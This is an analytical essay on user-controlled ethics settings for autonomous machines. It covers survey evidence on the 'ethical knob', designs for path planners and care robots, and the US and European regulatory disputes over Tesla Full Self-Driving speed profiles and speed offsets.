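All these studies used *convenience samples*, meaning they recruited people who were easy to reach. Bonnefon and colleagues paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, 25 cents each, and acknowledge that these workers do not necessarily represent the US population. Takaguchi and colleagues used similar services, and 64 per cent of their UK sample were women. Such samples can show that wording changes answers, since everyone in a study comes from the same pool, but they are a poor guide to what share of a country would buy a car.

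No one in the surveys bought anything. Respondents could rate their intention to buy at 5 out of 7 without spending anything, and they may have said what sounds decent. *Ethical dilemmas are really important to potential adopters of autonomous vehicles* (Gill, 2021) cites research on new products in which people who had stated a strong intention to adopt one got "cold feet" as the time approached, because they began to think more about its risks. Purchase intentions are even less relevant to robotaxis, because someone hailing a ride decides about one trip, probably with price and waiting time in mind, and may never ask what the car would do in a dilemma like the tunnel problem.

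The outcomes in these scenarios are unrealistically certain. Real traffic mostly involves small differences in risk, and people may be more willing to accept slightly more risk to protect others than to sacrifice their lives, as the German participants in Krügel and Uhl's *The risk ethics of autonomous vehicles* (2024) were.

Forced choices can also make people appear to have preferences they don't hold. Takaguchi and colleagues describe a follow-up to the Moral Machine that let respondents treat the two groups equally instead of saving one of them. About 40 per cent chose to do so.

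Most scenarios leave out fault, the reason that Robohub's readers gave most often. In *Ethics of Autonomous Vehicles*, Rafiee told Australian respondents the legal position in each of six crashes. In one, five pedestrians are crossing illegally and the car can spare them only by hitting a cyclist who has done nothing wrong. Users can't express a view about fault through a setting that only counts lives or only distinguishes occupants from pedestrians.

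### Experiments from 2025 and 2026

Kim (2025), in *Analysis of autonomous vehicle buyer's decisions*, directly tested whether having a choice makes people more willing to buy. Participants faced a crash in virtual reality. They trusted the technology more and were more willing to buy it when they could decide for themselves than when the system decided.

Asia Business Daily's *Can We Trust AI Decisions in Autonomous Vehicles?* describes an experiment in which 48 participants had five seconds to act after a sinkhole opened in the road. Going straight would kill the driver, turning right would endanger three pedestrians, and turning left would endanger two people in an oncoming vehicle. A voice in the car described the situation, and participants made safer decisions when it warned of danger than when it promised a good outcome.

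The result supports the idea that people like having a say, but the participants decided during the emergency, whereas someone using an ethical knob decides months earlier. Five seconds is also unrealistically long. A car at 50 km/h covers about 69 metres in that time, but braking at 8 metres per second squared would stop it in about 12 metres, so a passenger with five seconds to decide would seldom face unavoidable harm. If a few words from the car can change the choice, whoever writes those words also has some control over it.

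*Trust in Moral Machines* (Teychenié, Cloarec and Meyer-Waarden, 2026) tested 300 people each in the United States, Mexico and China, but assigned the car's setting instead of letting participants choose it. In the United States and Mexico, a program that minimised deaths in severe accidents increased how much more people trusted full automation than driver assistance. In China it had this effect only for mild accidents, and reduced trust when accidents were severe. If those differences hold up, a manufacturer that sold the same mandatory setting everywhere would gain trust in some markets and lose it in others.

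Researchers also disagree about whether crash settings matter much to buyers. Gill asked 1,006 people in the United States and 672 students to rate the obstacles to adopting driverless cars. They rated the choice between passenger and pedestrian as more important than any other technical, legal or ethical obstacle.

*Hands Off the Wheel, Hands Off the Choice?* (Kim, Cho and colleagues, 2026) found almost the opposite with 1,032 Korean respondents. They chose between cars rather than rating issues one by one. The cars differed in price, accident probability, who was liable, whom the car protected, and whether its algorithm was personalised. Whether the car protected the driver or the pedestrian had no significant effect on respondents' choices, while a lower accident probability substantially increased acceptance.

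The difference in method probably explains part of the disagreement. Almost anyone will say a question about a dying pedestrian is important, but asking people to choose between whole cars shows what they would give up to get the answer they prefer. Still, strong preferences in opposite directions can cancel out and leave an average effect near zero. Kim and colleagues found that men, city residents and people with lower incomes were more likely to prefer cars that protect the driver. If others felt as strongly about protecting pedestrians, a personal setting could satisfy both groups even though the average respondent seemed not to care.

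They also found that respondents were much more willing to accept a car if the manufacturer or software developer, not the driver, was responsible for accidents. This is more of a problem for the ethical knob, because a buyer who likes the idea of choosing a setting might like it less after learning that the choice could lead to a lawsuit or a higher insurance premium. Takaguchi and colleagues told their respondents to ignore liability, so their uptake figures leave this out.

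## Ways to build user control into a device

The control for a car's ethics setting could be a dial on the dashboard, a question in a taxi app, or a profile that software builds from the user's earlier answers. Survey respondents can say they would like to choose the setting without knowing which kind of control they would have to use. Each kind would require different things of the user and put other people at risk in different ways. Whoever builds one has six decisions to make.

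| Decision | Main options | Examples in a car |
|---|---|---|
| What the user sets | Weights between people, a driving style, rules, or limits | "Count my life 1.5 times", "drive gently", "never overtake a cyclist on a bend", "expose nobody to more than this risk" |
| What form the control takes | Presets, a continuous scale, written rules, a learned profile, or approval case by case | Three buttons, a dial, a list of instructions, a questionnaire, a prompt on the screen |
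| When the user sets it | At purchase, at the start of a trip, or during operation | In the showroom, in the taxi app, on the motorway |
| Who may set it | The owner, the present user, or a regulator | A parent, the teenager who has borrowed the car, the transport ministry |
| How far it may go | Any lawful value, values up to a cap, or a short certified list | A dial that stops at 0.75 |
| What applies if nobody chooses | A legal default, the maker's default, or no trip until the user decides | Equal weight for every life |

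A weight matters only when people's interests conflict, so the user may never notice its effect, whereas a driving style is noticeable within minutes. Rules are easy to state, but they cover only the situations their author thought of. A limit on the risk to any one person protects a cyclist however the user has set everything else, so it is the natural setting for a regulator to control.

The form of the control determines most of its costs.

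| Form | Cost to the user | Cost to third parties |
|---|---|---|
| Presets | None of them may match the user's view | One badly designed preset endangers people around every car that uses it |
| Continuous scale | It is hard to tell what a position means | Users can reach an extreme position without noticing |
| Written rules | The user has to foresee situations and remove contradictions | The car's behaviour is hard to predict where no rule applies |
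| Learned profile | Answering questions takes time, and the answers reveal personal views | Nobody can easily check beforehand how the car will treat them |
| Approval case by case | Prompts interrupt the trip, and emergencies leave no time to answer | Others wait for the answer, and a user tired of prompts may approve anything |

*Towards Moral Autonomous Systems* gives a reason to prefer rules that engineers write in advance. Anything they leave open for the customer then has a clear function, and they can verify that no choice violates a more general principle. One system it describes ranks principles such as "do no harm" and "do not damage property", then picks the action that violates the ranking least. Most people would find it easier to reorder such a list than to choose between settings of 0.6 and 0.7. But written rules work best where engineers can predict the situations, and somebody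 still has to turn sensor readings into a judgement about whether overtaking a cyclist with a metre to spare counts as harm.

The more often users can change the setting, the better it can fit each person and trip, but the less stable it is. A setting fixed at purchase is the simplest to certify and insure, but it also applies to the second owner and every later passenger. Asking at the start of each trip suits a robotaxi, though a commuter will probably stop reading the question after a week. A control that works during the trip lets people respond to what they see, but it also lets a passenger who is running late switch to a more aggressive driving style for ten minutes.

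Other people may be able to change a setting without the user's knowledge. Loke points out that connected devices may stay in use for a long time and need software upgrades over the internet. An upgrade could change what the "gentle" button does without changing its label. Outsiders could also tamper with a device, and Loke notes that people have known since 2008 that implanted defibrillators can be hacked. Passwords and identity checks help, but they make devices harder to use.

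The default matters more when the control is tedious to use. If writing a set of rules takes a whole evening, most users will never do it and will keep the default.

### A knob the car turns itself

In the original proposal, the weight the passenger sets stays the same in every crash. Iacca and colleagues instead had the car calculate the knob's position as a compromise between the passengers' preferences and social values. CartaBinaria's *Lesson 5_Ethical_Knob*, student notes on a lecture by Andrea Loreggia, one of the researchers, lists the inputs to this calculation. They are the number of pedestrians, how badly the car might hurt them, who the passengers are, how badly a swerve might hurt those passengers, and the moral attitude the passenger has selected.

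A neural network turns these inputs into a knob value, and the value determines whether the car turns or goes straight. The researchers found suitable networks with a *genetic algorithm*, a search method modelled on evolution:

1. The program creates a population of cars whose networks behave at random.
2. Each car faces simulated collisions and receives a score.
3. The cars with the best scores "reproduce", passing their networks on to the next generation.
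4. The program repeats the process until the population behaves well by the standard of the score.

The score depends partly on what other cars do, so the same act can score differently in a considerate population than in a selfish one. A car earns a reward for taking less risk with other people's lives than its neighbours do, by turning when the average car would go straight, and a punishment for going straight when the average car would turn.

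According to further student notes from CartaBinaria, the researchers measured how often a network chose the action that the scoring rule preferred. They also counted victims and compared the total with those of cars that always minimised deaths, always maximised them, or always took the optimal action. They concluded that suitable rewards and sanctions can lead a population to behave in socially valuable ways. The result is modest because the score already included the rewards and sanctions, and the algorithm searched for networks that scored well. The cars also had no memory, and the researchers left tests in a traffic simulator for later.

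A related simulation by Contissa and colleagues suggests that much depends on the size of the sanction. They gave 1,000 cars random knob positions and let the cars adjust them through experience over 1,000 rounds of conflicts between one passenger and one pedestrian. Choices carried a penalty, which could represent a fine, an insurance premium or a bad conscience. The population quickly became egoistic when the penalty was low and became altruistic when it was fairly high. These preliminary results fit the earlier doubt that an insurance surcharge of a couple of euros a year would change anyone's setting.

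A passenger could adjust Iacca and colleagues' knob only indirectly. If the network has learned that turning leads to a better outcome, it may set the knob to an altruistic value for an egoistic passenger. The passenger would also learn very little from the value. In the earlier example with a tipping point of 0.64, outputs of 0.1 and 0.6 both make the car swerve. Because the network takes the situation into account when it sets the value, the value need not reflect a stable view about whose life counts for more.

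### Weights in a path planner

*An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles* puts the ethical choice into the software that steers the car from moment to moment. At each step, the planner does four things.

1. It generates many possible paths and estimates the risk that each path imposes on each road user.
2. It sorts the paths into four levels of validity. The car may take a path that exceeds a *maximum acceptable risk* only if it has no better option.
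3. It calculates a cost for every path in the best available level.
4. It follows the cheapest path, then starts again.

Risk here means the probability of a collision multiplied by the expected harm. The probability comes from a neural network that predicts where other people will move. The harm is a number from 0 to 1 that the researchers derived from American crash records. It depends on speed, mass, and the angle and place of impact, and leaves out age, gender and property damage.

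Mass matters because a collision changes the lighter party's speed much more. When *A* collides with *B*, and *B* is standing still, the change in *A*'s speed is

Δ*v*<sub>A</sub> = *v* × *m*<sub>B</sub> / (*m*<sub>A</sub> + *m*<sub>B</sub>)

where *v* is the speed of impact. The result is the same if *A* is the one standing still. If a 1,500-kilogram car hits an 80-kilogram pedestrian at 50 km/h, the pedestrian's speed changes by about 47.5 km/h and the car's by 2.5. The same probability of a collision thus means a far greater risk for the pedestrian.

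In normal driving, the cost of a path combines risk, travel time and comfort. When the car has no valid path left, only risk counts. Four principles determine the cost of risk:

- The *Bayes* principle lowers the average risk to everyone.
- The *equality* principle lowers the differences between people's risks.
- The *maximin* principle lowers the worst possible injury, even if it is improbable.
- The *responsibility* principle gives less weight to the risk of people who caused the danger, for example by breaking a traffic rule. Motor vehicles always bear a small share of responsibility because of their mass.

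An example with invented figures shows what the weights do. A car overtaking a cyclist can pass close to the cyclist, or pass wide and come near a crash barrier.

| Path | Passenger's risk | Cyclist's risk | Average | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pass close | 1 | 5 | 3 | 4 |
| Pass wide | 4 | 4 | 4 | 0 |

If only the average counts, the car passes close, because 3 is less than 4. If the average and the difference have equal weight, passing close scores 3 + 4 = 7 and passing wide scores 4 + 0 = 4, so the car passes wide. It switches to the wide path once the weight on the difference is more than a quarter of the weight on the average. The wide path is fairer to the cyclist but raises the total risk from 6 to 8.

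These weights apply to principles rather than people, and none of them gives the passenger priority. They would let users influence how the car combines several people's risks, which the ethical knob leaves to the designer.

The researchers tested the planner in 2,000 simulated scenarios on city streets, country roads and motorways. They took some scenarios from recorded traffic and built others to be dangerous. They gave the principles equal weight and compared the planner with a selfish one, which accounted only for its own car's risk, and a standard one, which did not account for risk. They looked at the 100 highest risks for each group of road users. Pedestrians and cyclists faced much lower risks with the ethical planner than with the selfish one, while the car's own risk was about the same.

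In the simulated crashes, total harm to people outside the car was similar under the ethical and selfish planners, which the researchers attribute to inaccuracies in the risk model and the small number of crashes. The test is therefore better evidence that the planner redistributes the risk it calculates than that it prevents injuries. The researchers left out the responsibility principle because the simulated road users did not react to the car.

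An engineer could already change the weights because the code is public, but passengers have no way to adjust them. The experiment also used only one set of weights, so it doesn't show how the car would behave at other settings users might prefer. Some parameters are better suited to user control than others. A passenger might reasonably trade comfort against travel time. But raising the maximum acceptable risk would let the car overtake the cyclist when it would otherwise wait, saving the passenger a minute by putting the cyclist at greater risk.

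### A driving system trained on people's judgements

*The Ethical Decision Head* describes a component that takes over only when braking can't prevent a collision, then holds the car's course or swerves left or right. The researchers wrote 200 scenarios and reduced each to a list of 40 numbers, such as the car's speed and the number of pedestrians in each direction. The lists match a driving simulator's format, but the experiment consisted of single decisions about them, with no simulated driving.

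A rulebook supplied the correct answer under each moral theory. The utilitarian answer was the action that hit the fewest pedestrians. The Kantian answer was always to stay in lane.

Human feedback came from two raters, recruited from a college population, who had never studied these theories. They compared pairs of outcomes and picked the more ethical one. From their choices, the software learned to give each action a score, using a standard formula for the probability that a rater prefers *A* to *B*:

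*P* = 1 / (1 + *e*<sup>−(score of A − score of B)</sup>)

Equal scores give 50 per cent, and a lead of one point gives about 73 per cent. The researchers then trained the component on a reward weighted 70 per cent on this learned score and 30 per cent on fixed safety rules.

Under the Kantian rule, the component learned to hold course every time. The researchers treat this only as a check that the training worked, since a program that ignored its input would do equally well. Under the utilitarian rule, it answered 17 of 40 test scenarios correctly (42.5 per cent). Without human feedback, accuracy peaked at 90.3 per cent. The researchers conclude that the raters rewarded self-sacrifice and inaction over saving more people, and that the component learned this preference from them.

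That conclusion goes further than the evidence. The component often swerved right but never left, although left was the correct answer in half the scenarios. A preference for self-sacrifice or inaction would not obviously make it treat left and right differently, so a fault in training may explain part of the result. The paper also says the learned score fitted noise in the ratings. The two accuracy figures may not be comparable either, since 36 correct answers out of 40 would be 90 per cent and 37 would be 92.5.

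Passengers could not adjust this system, because the engineers choose the theory before training. A manufacturer could train several versions and sell them as presets, but the labels might mislead buyers. Someone who chose "utilitarian" could get a car that departs from the utilitarian answer more often than not. Anyone offering learned presets would need to test how each one behaves and describe that behavior to users.

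### Everyday functions

The genetic knob and the Ethical Decision Head both deal with crashes. Fossa argues that the debate about user autonomy has concentrated on such cases and has given engineers little they can use. Researchers should also, in Fossa's view, ask for each function of present-day cars whether autonomy requires the user to keep control of it.

Fossa's own example is route planning. A driver can ignore a navigation system's advice, but a driverless car follows the route it has calculated. This frees the passenger's time and makes unfamiliar places easier to reach. The car could also take them along roads that collect personal data, or past a shop that has paid for the detour. Letting users set their own criteria would help, but stored preferences won't suit every trip. Someone who normally avoids a neighbourhood they consider unsafe may want to go straight through it on an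 emergency trip to hospital, as they would if they were driving.

Fossa also sees a drawback for other people. If every passenger controls the route in detail, a city is less able to reduce congestion and emissions by spreading out traffic.

Everyday choices cannot be fully separated from dangerous ones, though. In the path planner, the same limit determines both whether the car waits behind a cyclist and how much danger the cyclist faces.

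### When several people's settings conflict

In 2019 Beishui Liao, Marija Slavkovik and Leendert van der Torre proposed Jiminy, an architecture for reaching moral agreements among a machine's stakeholders, including its manufacturer, its users, and the society whose norms and laws apply to it. The software represents each party's views as norms, derives arguments from them, and uses formal logic to determine which arguments can be defended against the others.

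Suppose two passengers share a car, and one wants the fastest route while the other wants to avoid residential streets. If the law closes a street to through traffic, the legal argument defeats the argument for the shortcut, whatever either passenger prefers. If the street is open, no legal argument applies and the passengers' arguments conflict. The system then needs another rule to decide whose view prevails, and whoever writes that rule has considerable power over the result.

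In *The Runtime Dimension of Ethics in Self-Adaptive Systems*, Autili, Memon and colleagues (2026) propose that devices collect and revise people's preferences while operating, and negotiate between those preferences within limits set by law. Designers would leave "empty slots" for the preferences and specify how the device fills them, detects conflicts and enforces the legal limits. Autili, Memon and colleagues object to frameworks that use predefined rules to derive a single ethical theory from stakeholders' values, because people's preferences differ, change with the situation, and are often unknown when engineers design the device.

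One example is a drone that monitors the environment. Aviation rules are fixed, but within them the drone can fly more or less often. More frequent flights produce better data but disturb wildlife and intrude on people living nearby. The right balance may depend on the season, or on whether the drone is over a nature reserve or a housing estate, so it might have to negotiate among its operators, the residents and the demands of conservation.

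Residents are hard to include in the negotiation because people under a flight path may have neither a robot nor a moral profile. In the same group's robot experiments, each party had both. Autili and colleagues recognise that the choice of participants, and of what they must disclose, affects whether the outcome is legitimate. They pose this as a research question and do not offer a working system.

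Negotiation can also reward people for misstating their views. Suppose two passengers share a car with an ethical knob, and the car takes the midpoint of their settings. One wants 0.4 and the other wants 0.6, so honest answers produce 0.5. If the second passenger claims to want 0.8, the midpoint becomes 0.6, which is what that passenger wanted. Pedestrians can't counter this because they have no setting. A cap would limit the effect of exaggeration, but it would not make anyone's answer more honest.

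### A care robot and a patient's medicine

Suppose Maria, who is 80 and lives alone, has a robot that reminds her to take a vitamin in the morning and a blood thinner in the evening. Skipping the vitamin hardly matters, but repeatedly missing the blood thinner could cause a stroke. Control over the robot might be divided like this.

| Choice | Maria | Her clinician | The law |
|---|---|---|---|
| The medicine and its dose | May refuse to take it | Prescribes it | Says who may prescribe, and protects a competent adult's right to refuse |
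| The time of the reminder | Picks the time | Sets the hours within which the dose is safe | Leaves this open |
| Reminders after she says "not now" | Decides how many | Recommends a minimum for the blood thinner | Forbids force |
| Reports of missed doses | Decides who receives them | Advises which missed doses matter | Protects health data and defines any exceptions |

Engineers could write a rule for what the robot should do when Maria refuses the blood thinner a second time, or the robot could learn one from examples. *Towards Moral Autonomous Systems* describes a system that learns from pairs of actions, one more ethical than the other. Each action has whole-number scores for features such as harm, benefit and respect for autonomy.

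In an example with invented scores, telling the clinic that Maria missed a vitamin prevents no harm and reduces her autonomy by 2 points, so the trainers prefer that the robot accept her refusal. Telling the clinic that she missed her blood thinner a second time also reduces her autonomy by 2 points but prevents 4 points of harm, so they prefer that the robot report it. From these two cases, the robot could learn to report whenever doing so prevents at least 1 point of harm, or only when it prevents at least 4. Both rules fit the examples, so whoever picks the next example decides how readily the robot reports on Maria.

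Suppose Maria switches off all reports to the clinic. The robot has to check that the instruction came from her and not from a visiting nephew, without making the check so awkward that she gives up. It should then tell her that nobody at the clinic will know if she misses a dose. Because this change is so serious, it might ask her to confirm the next morning. It should not ask the clinician for permission, because Millar's objection to placing an expert between a competent patient and the switch fully applies here. If she only turns down the volume, the robot should do so without any of these steps.

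The clinic also has to know that reports are off. Otherwise, a nurse who sees no alerts will assume that Maria has taken every tablet. A notice that reporting has stopped reveals something about her, but much less than a list of missed doses would. It also lets the clinician call her and try to change her mind.

Even with reports turned on, the clinic could trust the robot too much. Loke warns that health devices can create false optimism by narrowing attention to what they measure. A robot that records when Maria opens the dispenser would count a tablet she dropped down the sink as taken.

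Maria has so much control over how the device acts in this example because most of the risk falls on her. If the medicine were for infectious tuberculosis, an interrupted course could endanger everyone who shared a room with her. Some countries allow the authorities to order supervised treatment in such cases. Under such an order, Maria could still choose the time of the reminder but could no longer switch off the reports.

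## Tesla's speed profiles as a user setting in use

Tesla drivers already have a control that trades their own time against other people's safety. It comes with Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, software that steers, brakes, changes lanes and follows a route on any type of road. In the United States, the driver chooses among five driving styles, from "Sloth" to "Mad Max".

FSD tests only part of the ethical knob, because it requires a supervising driver. It is a Level 2 system, and Tesla reminds drivers in *Full Self-Driving (Supervised)*, a chapter of the US owner's manual, that they are driving the car "at all times". A cabin camera checks that they are watching the road. Unlike the passenger at Millar's tunnel, a driver who dislikes what the car is doing can brake or take the wheel. The profiles can still show whether a stored setting lets people control a machine's everyday behaviour,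 and whether regulators can keep it within limits.

### What the profiles change

| Profile | Speed | Lanes |
|---|---|---|
| Sloth | Under the speed limit | More cautious choice of lane than Chill |
| Chill | That of the slower lanes | Few lane changes |
| Standard | "Normal", adjusted to the flow of traffic | No separate description |
| Hurry | Faster | More frequent lane changes |
| Mad Max | Faster than Hurry | More frequent lane changes than Hurry |

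None of these definitions contains a number, and only Sloth's refers to the speed limit. That definition varies between editions of Tesla's *Full Self-Driving (Supervised)*. In an August 2026 edition for another model, Sloth drives "at or below" the limit. Besides the profile, the car's speed depends on navigation data, records from other Teslas, the speed of nearby vehicles and the posted limit.

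Drivers used to have more exact control over speed. Tesla's *Full Self-Driving (Supervised)* (April 2025) describes three profiles and a separate "Max Speed Offset", the percentage by which the car could exceed the detected speed limit. Version 14 of the software replaced this system in October 2025. The Sloth profile came with version 14.1, and Mad Max, a name Tesla had used before, returned with 14.1.2, according to Tesla North's *Tesla Is Making FSD Drive Slower on Purpose for New Owners* (2026). In the release notes, reproduced in Tessie's *Version 2025.32.8.20*, Tesla told drivers that a more assertive profile now meant a higher maximum speed. The scroll wheel that had set the exact offset would switch profiles instead.

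The default profile has also changed, from Standard in April 2025 to Sloth. A cautious default should protect people outside the car, but probably less than a default setting for how the car acts in a crash would. Anyone who finds the car too slow has a reason to change the profile on the first trip, and the car keeps the new profile for the next one.

### The federal investigation

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator, was already investigating FSD when Mad Max arrived. NHTSA opened the investigation on 7 October 2025, according to its *Traffic safety violations while Full Self Driving ("FSD") is engaged* (2025). It covered about 2.9 million vehicles and began with 58 reports, which included 14 crashes and 23 injuries but no deaths.

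Later that month, Shepardson reported for Reuters that NHTSA had asked Tesla for information about Mad Max. Some drivers had written on social media that cars in this mode could exceed the speed limit. The agency added that the human driver is "fully responsible" for obeying traffic law. Tesla did not immediately respond to Reuters, but reposted a message praising how the mode weaves through traffic and recommending it to people running late.

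The 58 reports don't measure the effect of Mad Max, because they predate its release and the investigation concerns cars that ran red lights or drove against the direction of traffic, not cars that drove too fast. They also don't provide a crash rate. Forty-four were complaints to NHTSA, and only three of those involved a crash. Eleven of the other 14 did, as expected, because those came from the media and from crash reports that manufacturers have to file. A fair comparison of profiles would need the distance people drove in each one, on similar roads and in similar conditions.

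On 3 December 2025, NHTSA asked Tesla for material to assess how well FSD detects and responds to signals, signs and lane markings (*Information Request ID PE25012-01*, 2025). By early December 2026, no closure or upgrade of the investigation, and no recall, had become public.

Two other NHTSA files are easy to confuse with this one, but neither concerns the profiles that owners choose. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) records an investigation that the agency moved to a more advanced stage in March 2026. The investigation covers about 3.2 million vehicles and examines whether FSD detects when its view of the road has deteriorated and warns the driver. *NHTSA weighs probe into claims Tesla Robotaxis speed in school zones* (Lambert, 2026) describes the second file, a petition about Tesla's fleet of about 1,000 Robotaxis.

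### The rolling-stop recall

An earlier set of profiles led to a recall. Version 10.3 of the FSD test software offered Chill, Average and Assertive, and InsideEVs noted that Average and Assertive allowed a *rolling stop*, in which the car passes a stop sign slowly without halting. Rolling stops are illegal, and in early 2022 Tesla recalled about 54,000 cars in the United States to disable the function through a software update.

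The recall therefore concerned one behaviour that two profiles shared. Drivers who chose those profiles had not necessarily wanted it, because the profiles also controlled following distance and lane changes. Someone who chose Average because Chill left too large a gap got rolling stops as well. Inverardi's complaint about accept-or-refuse choices applies here, even though drivers had three options.

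In 2022, the remedy for rolling stops, which are illegal, was to remove the option. Speeding is also illegal, but NHTSA has so far emphasised the driver's duty to obey the law, possibly because a driver can see the speedometer and slow down, whereas a rolling stop is over in a couple of seconds. That reasoning works only if the driver can conveniently limit the car's speed.

### Choosing a name and choosing a speed

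In July 2026, a police officer in Quebec stopped the editor of an electric-car news site who was showing FSD to two friends. Electrek's *Tesla ‘Full Self-Driving’ got me a speeding ticket* (2026) gives his account. He had switched the system on in the Standard profile less than two minutes earlier, and it had reached 78 km/h in a 50 km/h zone. He accepted that he had to pay the fine, but complained that he would once have set an offset of 15 km/h, which would have kept the car at about 65 km/h.

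Every profile was now either too slow or too fast for him. The car could still warn him about his speed, but he couldn't set a maximum. He therefore used FSD less on ordinary roads, though he was still happy with it on the motorway.

In January 2026, the news site Teslarati had posted about a car in Mad Max, the most aggressive profile, doing 32 mph in a 35 mph zone. A car in the profile that Tesla describes as normal drove 56 per cent over the limit on another road. These single incidents don't show how the profiles behave on average, but they do show that someone who knows only a profile's name can't reliably predict whether the car will break the law.

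Software updates make it even harder to predict how the car will drive under a given profile. After version 14.2.1, a reviewer at Teslarati found that Hurry seemed to go no more than 10 mph over the limit on highways, and that switching down to it from Mad Max made the car brake abruptly. Teslarati's *Tesla’s AI lead doubles down on FSD’s speed strategy* reports complaints that the profiles change from one update to the next, sometimes drastically. As with the upgraded "gentle" button, an owner who deliberately chooses Hurry can authorise driving they have never seen.

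Tesla has refused to bring back the exact speed control. On 3 August 2026, its head of AI, Ashok Elluswamy, wrote, "Max speed control is an anti pattern." In engineering, an anti-pattern is a common solution that tends to cause more trouble than it saves. He added that Tesla was working on learning users' "implied preferences" instead.

His view has some merit. A fixed maximum can keep a car far slower than the cars around it, and the right speed depends on the road, the weather and the traffic. An offset also depends on the car having the correct speed limit, and one Australian owner replied to Elluswamy that wrong speed zones were his main reason for taking over. But these are better reasons to let the car drive below a maximum, or to let the driver change it easily, than to deny the driver a maximum altogether.

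Implied preferences can also be hard to learn from a driver's inaction. A driver who does nothing while the car does 78 in a 50 zone may be content with the speed, or may not have looked at the speedometer yet. Software that treated inaction as approval would learn to speed from inattentive drivers.

Another owner replied that Tesla should accept liability for speeding tickets, which drivers pay for now. In August 2026, TechRadar's *'I wasn’t driving. I had Autopilot on'* described a driver in Parker, Colorado, whom police had stopped at 64 mph in a 45 mph zone. The driver blamed the software, and the police replied that driver assistance "does not replace the driver". Holding the driver responsible is not absurd, since a driver can always brake, but owners can limit the car's speed in advance only by picking a named profile whose behavior Tesla controls.

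### The European dispute over speeding

European drivers have a different control. The Dutch vehicle authority, RDW, approved FSD on 10 April 2026, according to Heise's *Tesla's FSD approved in the Netherlands*, and several other countries then recognised the approval. RDW describes FSD as driver assistance and warns that the European and American versions are not comparable.

The European edition of Tesla's *Full Self-Driving (Supervised)* describes two settings instead of profiles. *Speed Offset* fixes the maximum speed at a chosen percentage above the limit the car has detected. *Contextual Max Speed* lets the car adjust the maximum based on what its cameras detect. Drivers can also raise or lower the maximum with the scroll wheel. Tesla therefore gives Europeans much the same control that Elluswamy rejected. The options also differ in Australia, where The Driven found four profiles and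 no Mad Max.

The offset gives drivers exact control, but it also lets them tell a car in advance to break the speed limit on every street it uses. Sweden's transport administration objected to this in a letter of 30 April, which Reuters obtained and Claims Journal's *Sweden May Oppose Tesla’s Supervised Self-Driving Tech in Europe Over Speeding Concerns* (2026) reprinted. The agency wanted EU countries to reject FSD unless Tesla removed the feature, arguing that systematic speeding could undermine the law and the safety benefits of automation. Officials in Estonia and Denmark pointed out that the driver remains responsible. According to InsideEVs, Tesla takes the same position, saying that the human is ultimately in control and can take over at any time.

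Tesla made a more detailed case for letting the car exceed the speed limit on its own in *Article 39*, named after the EU provision under which it sought approval for technology that existing rules don't accommodate. The company asked for five exemptions from UN Regulation 171, which covers driver-assistance systems, including one that would let the car exceed the detected limit to match surrounding traffic. Tesla examined 708 randomly selected European driving samples in which the system had exceeded the limit. In 98 per cent of the high-speed cases, the car drove no faster than the median speed of nearby traffic, and in 99.9 per cent of cases it never went faster than the fastest vehicle around it.

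This is reasonable evidence that the car doesn't race ahead of other traffic. But the standard is how fast other drivers go, and they may all be speeding past a school. The median doesn't account for a cyclist or a child at the kerb. If most of the surrounding cars ran the same software, they would largely be matching one another.

Tesla also reports 40 to 69 per cent fewer major collisions in North America with FSD than when people drive Teslas themselves with active safety features. It acknowledges that these comparisons do not account for weather, time of day or traffic density, and that drivers choose when to switch the system on. Tesla breaks the figures down by road type and by whether FSD was active, but not by speed profile, so they can't show whether a fast profile is as safe as a slow one.

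Opposition grew in September 2026. *Tesla Full Self-Driving repeatedly exceeded speed limits* (Sinkewicz, 2026) reports that a Belgian road-safety group tested FSD around Brussels and found that it exceeded the limit in most of the route's 30 km/h zones and tried to pass cyclists where this was prohibited. Six days later, the European Transport Safety Council (ETSC), which campaigns for safer roads, published *Tesla FSD speed offset function breaches UN and EU rules* (2026) and asked governments to reject both speed functions.

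The legal position differs between the two functions. Finland's regulator, Traficom, agrees that contextual speed departs from current legislation, and Tesla's request for an exemption implies the same. None of Tesla's five requests mentions a driver-set offset, which suggests that Tesla thought the existing rules already allowed one. ETSC disagrees that the rules allow it.

ETSC had argued for stricter rules since at least 2023. According to a UN working party's record on GlobalAutoRegs, its representative saw no justification for letting drivers set a speed above the limit, but would have let them override the system with the accelerator pedal. A driver has to keep pressing the pedal to speed, whereas a stored offset still applies after the driver has stopped thinking about it. However, Tesla currently warns that pressing the pedal while FSD is active may prevent the car from braking for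 obstacles.

### From 50 per cent to 10

Tesla's most important response was to change the setting. Germany's transport ministry announced on 6 October that it had agreed with Tesla on a maximum offset of 10 per cent, reasoning that slightly exceeding the speed limit can sometimes help traffic flow. Nedelea reports in *Tesla FSD Just Got The Green Light From Germany* that Tesla also offered to rename the system "Tesla Assisted Driving". Afonso (2026) reports in *Tesla FSD Speed Margin Cut to 10% From 50%* that on 3 November RDW said it had approved changes Tesla had requested, including a cut in the maximum offset from 50 per cent to 10.

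A simple calculation shows what the cut means for a pedestrian. Suppose someone steps out just far enough ahead that a car travelling at the limit, *L*, would stop in time. A faster car, travelling at *u*, brakes equally hard over the same distance and hits the person at speed *v*:

*v*² = *u*² − *L*²

The formula ignores reaction time, which would make the faster car's result worse.

| Speed limit | Offset | Car's speed | Time saved per kilometre | Speed at impact |
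|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 km/h | 10 per cent | 33 km/h | 11 seconds | 14 km/h |
| 30 km/h | 50 per cent | 45 km/h | 40 seconds | 34 km/h |
| 50 km/h | 10 per cent | 55 km/h | 7 seconds | 23 km/h |
| 50 km/h | 50 per cent | 75 km/h | 24 seconds | 56 km/h |

With the old maximum, a driver in a 50 km/h zone could have saved less than half a minute per kilometre, but the car would have hit this pedestrian at 56 km/h. RDW had approved the version with that maximum in April, so a regulator's approval doesn't guarantee that a range of settings is well chosen. The new maximum is much safer but still lets drivers save a setting that exceeds the legal limit.

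The cap also depends on the car detecting the speed limit correctly, because the offset applies to the detected limit. A car that mistakes a 30 zone for a 50 zone could drive at 55 without exceeding the cap. *Tesla 'Full Self-Driving' One Step Closer To Recreating Human Driving* (Woodard, 2026) reports study results in which FSD misidentified road signs. A regulator that wants to limit how the car drives, and not just which settings it offers, has to test it on the road, as the Belgian group did.

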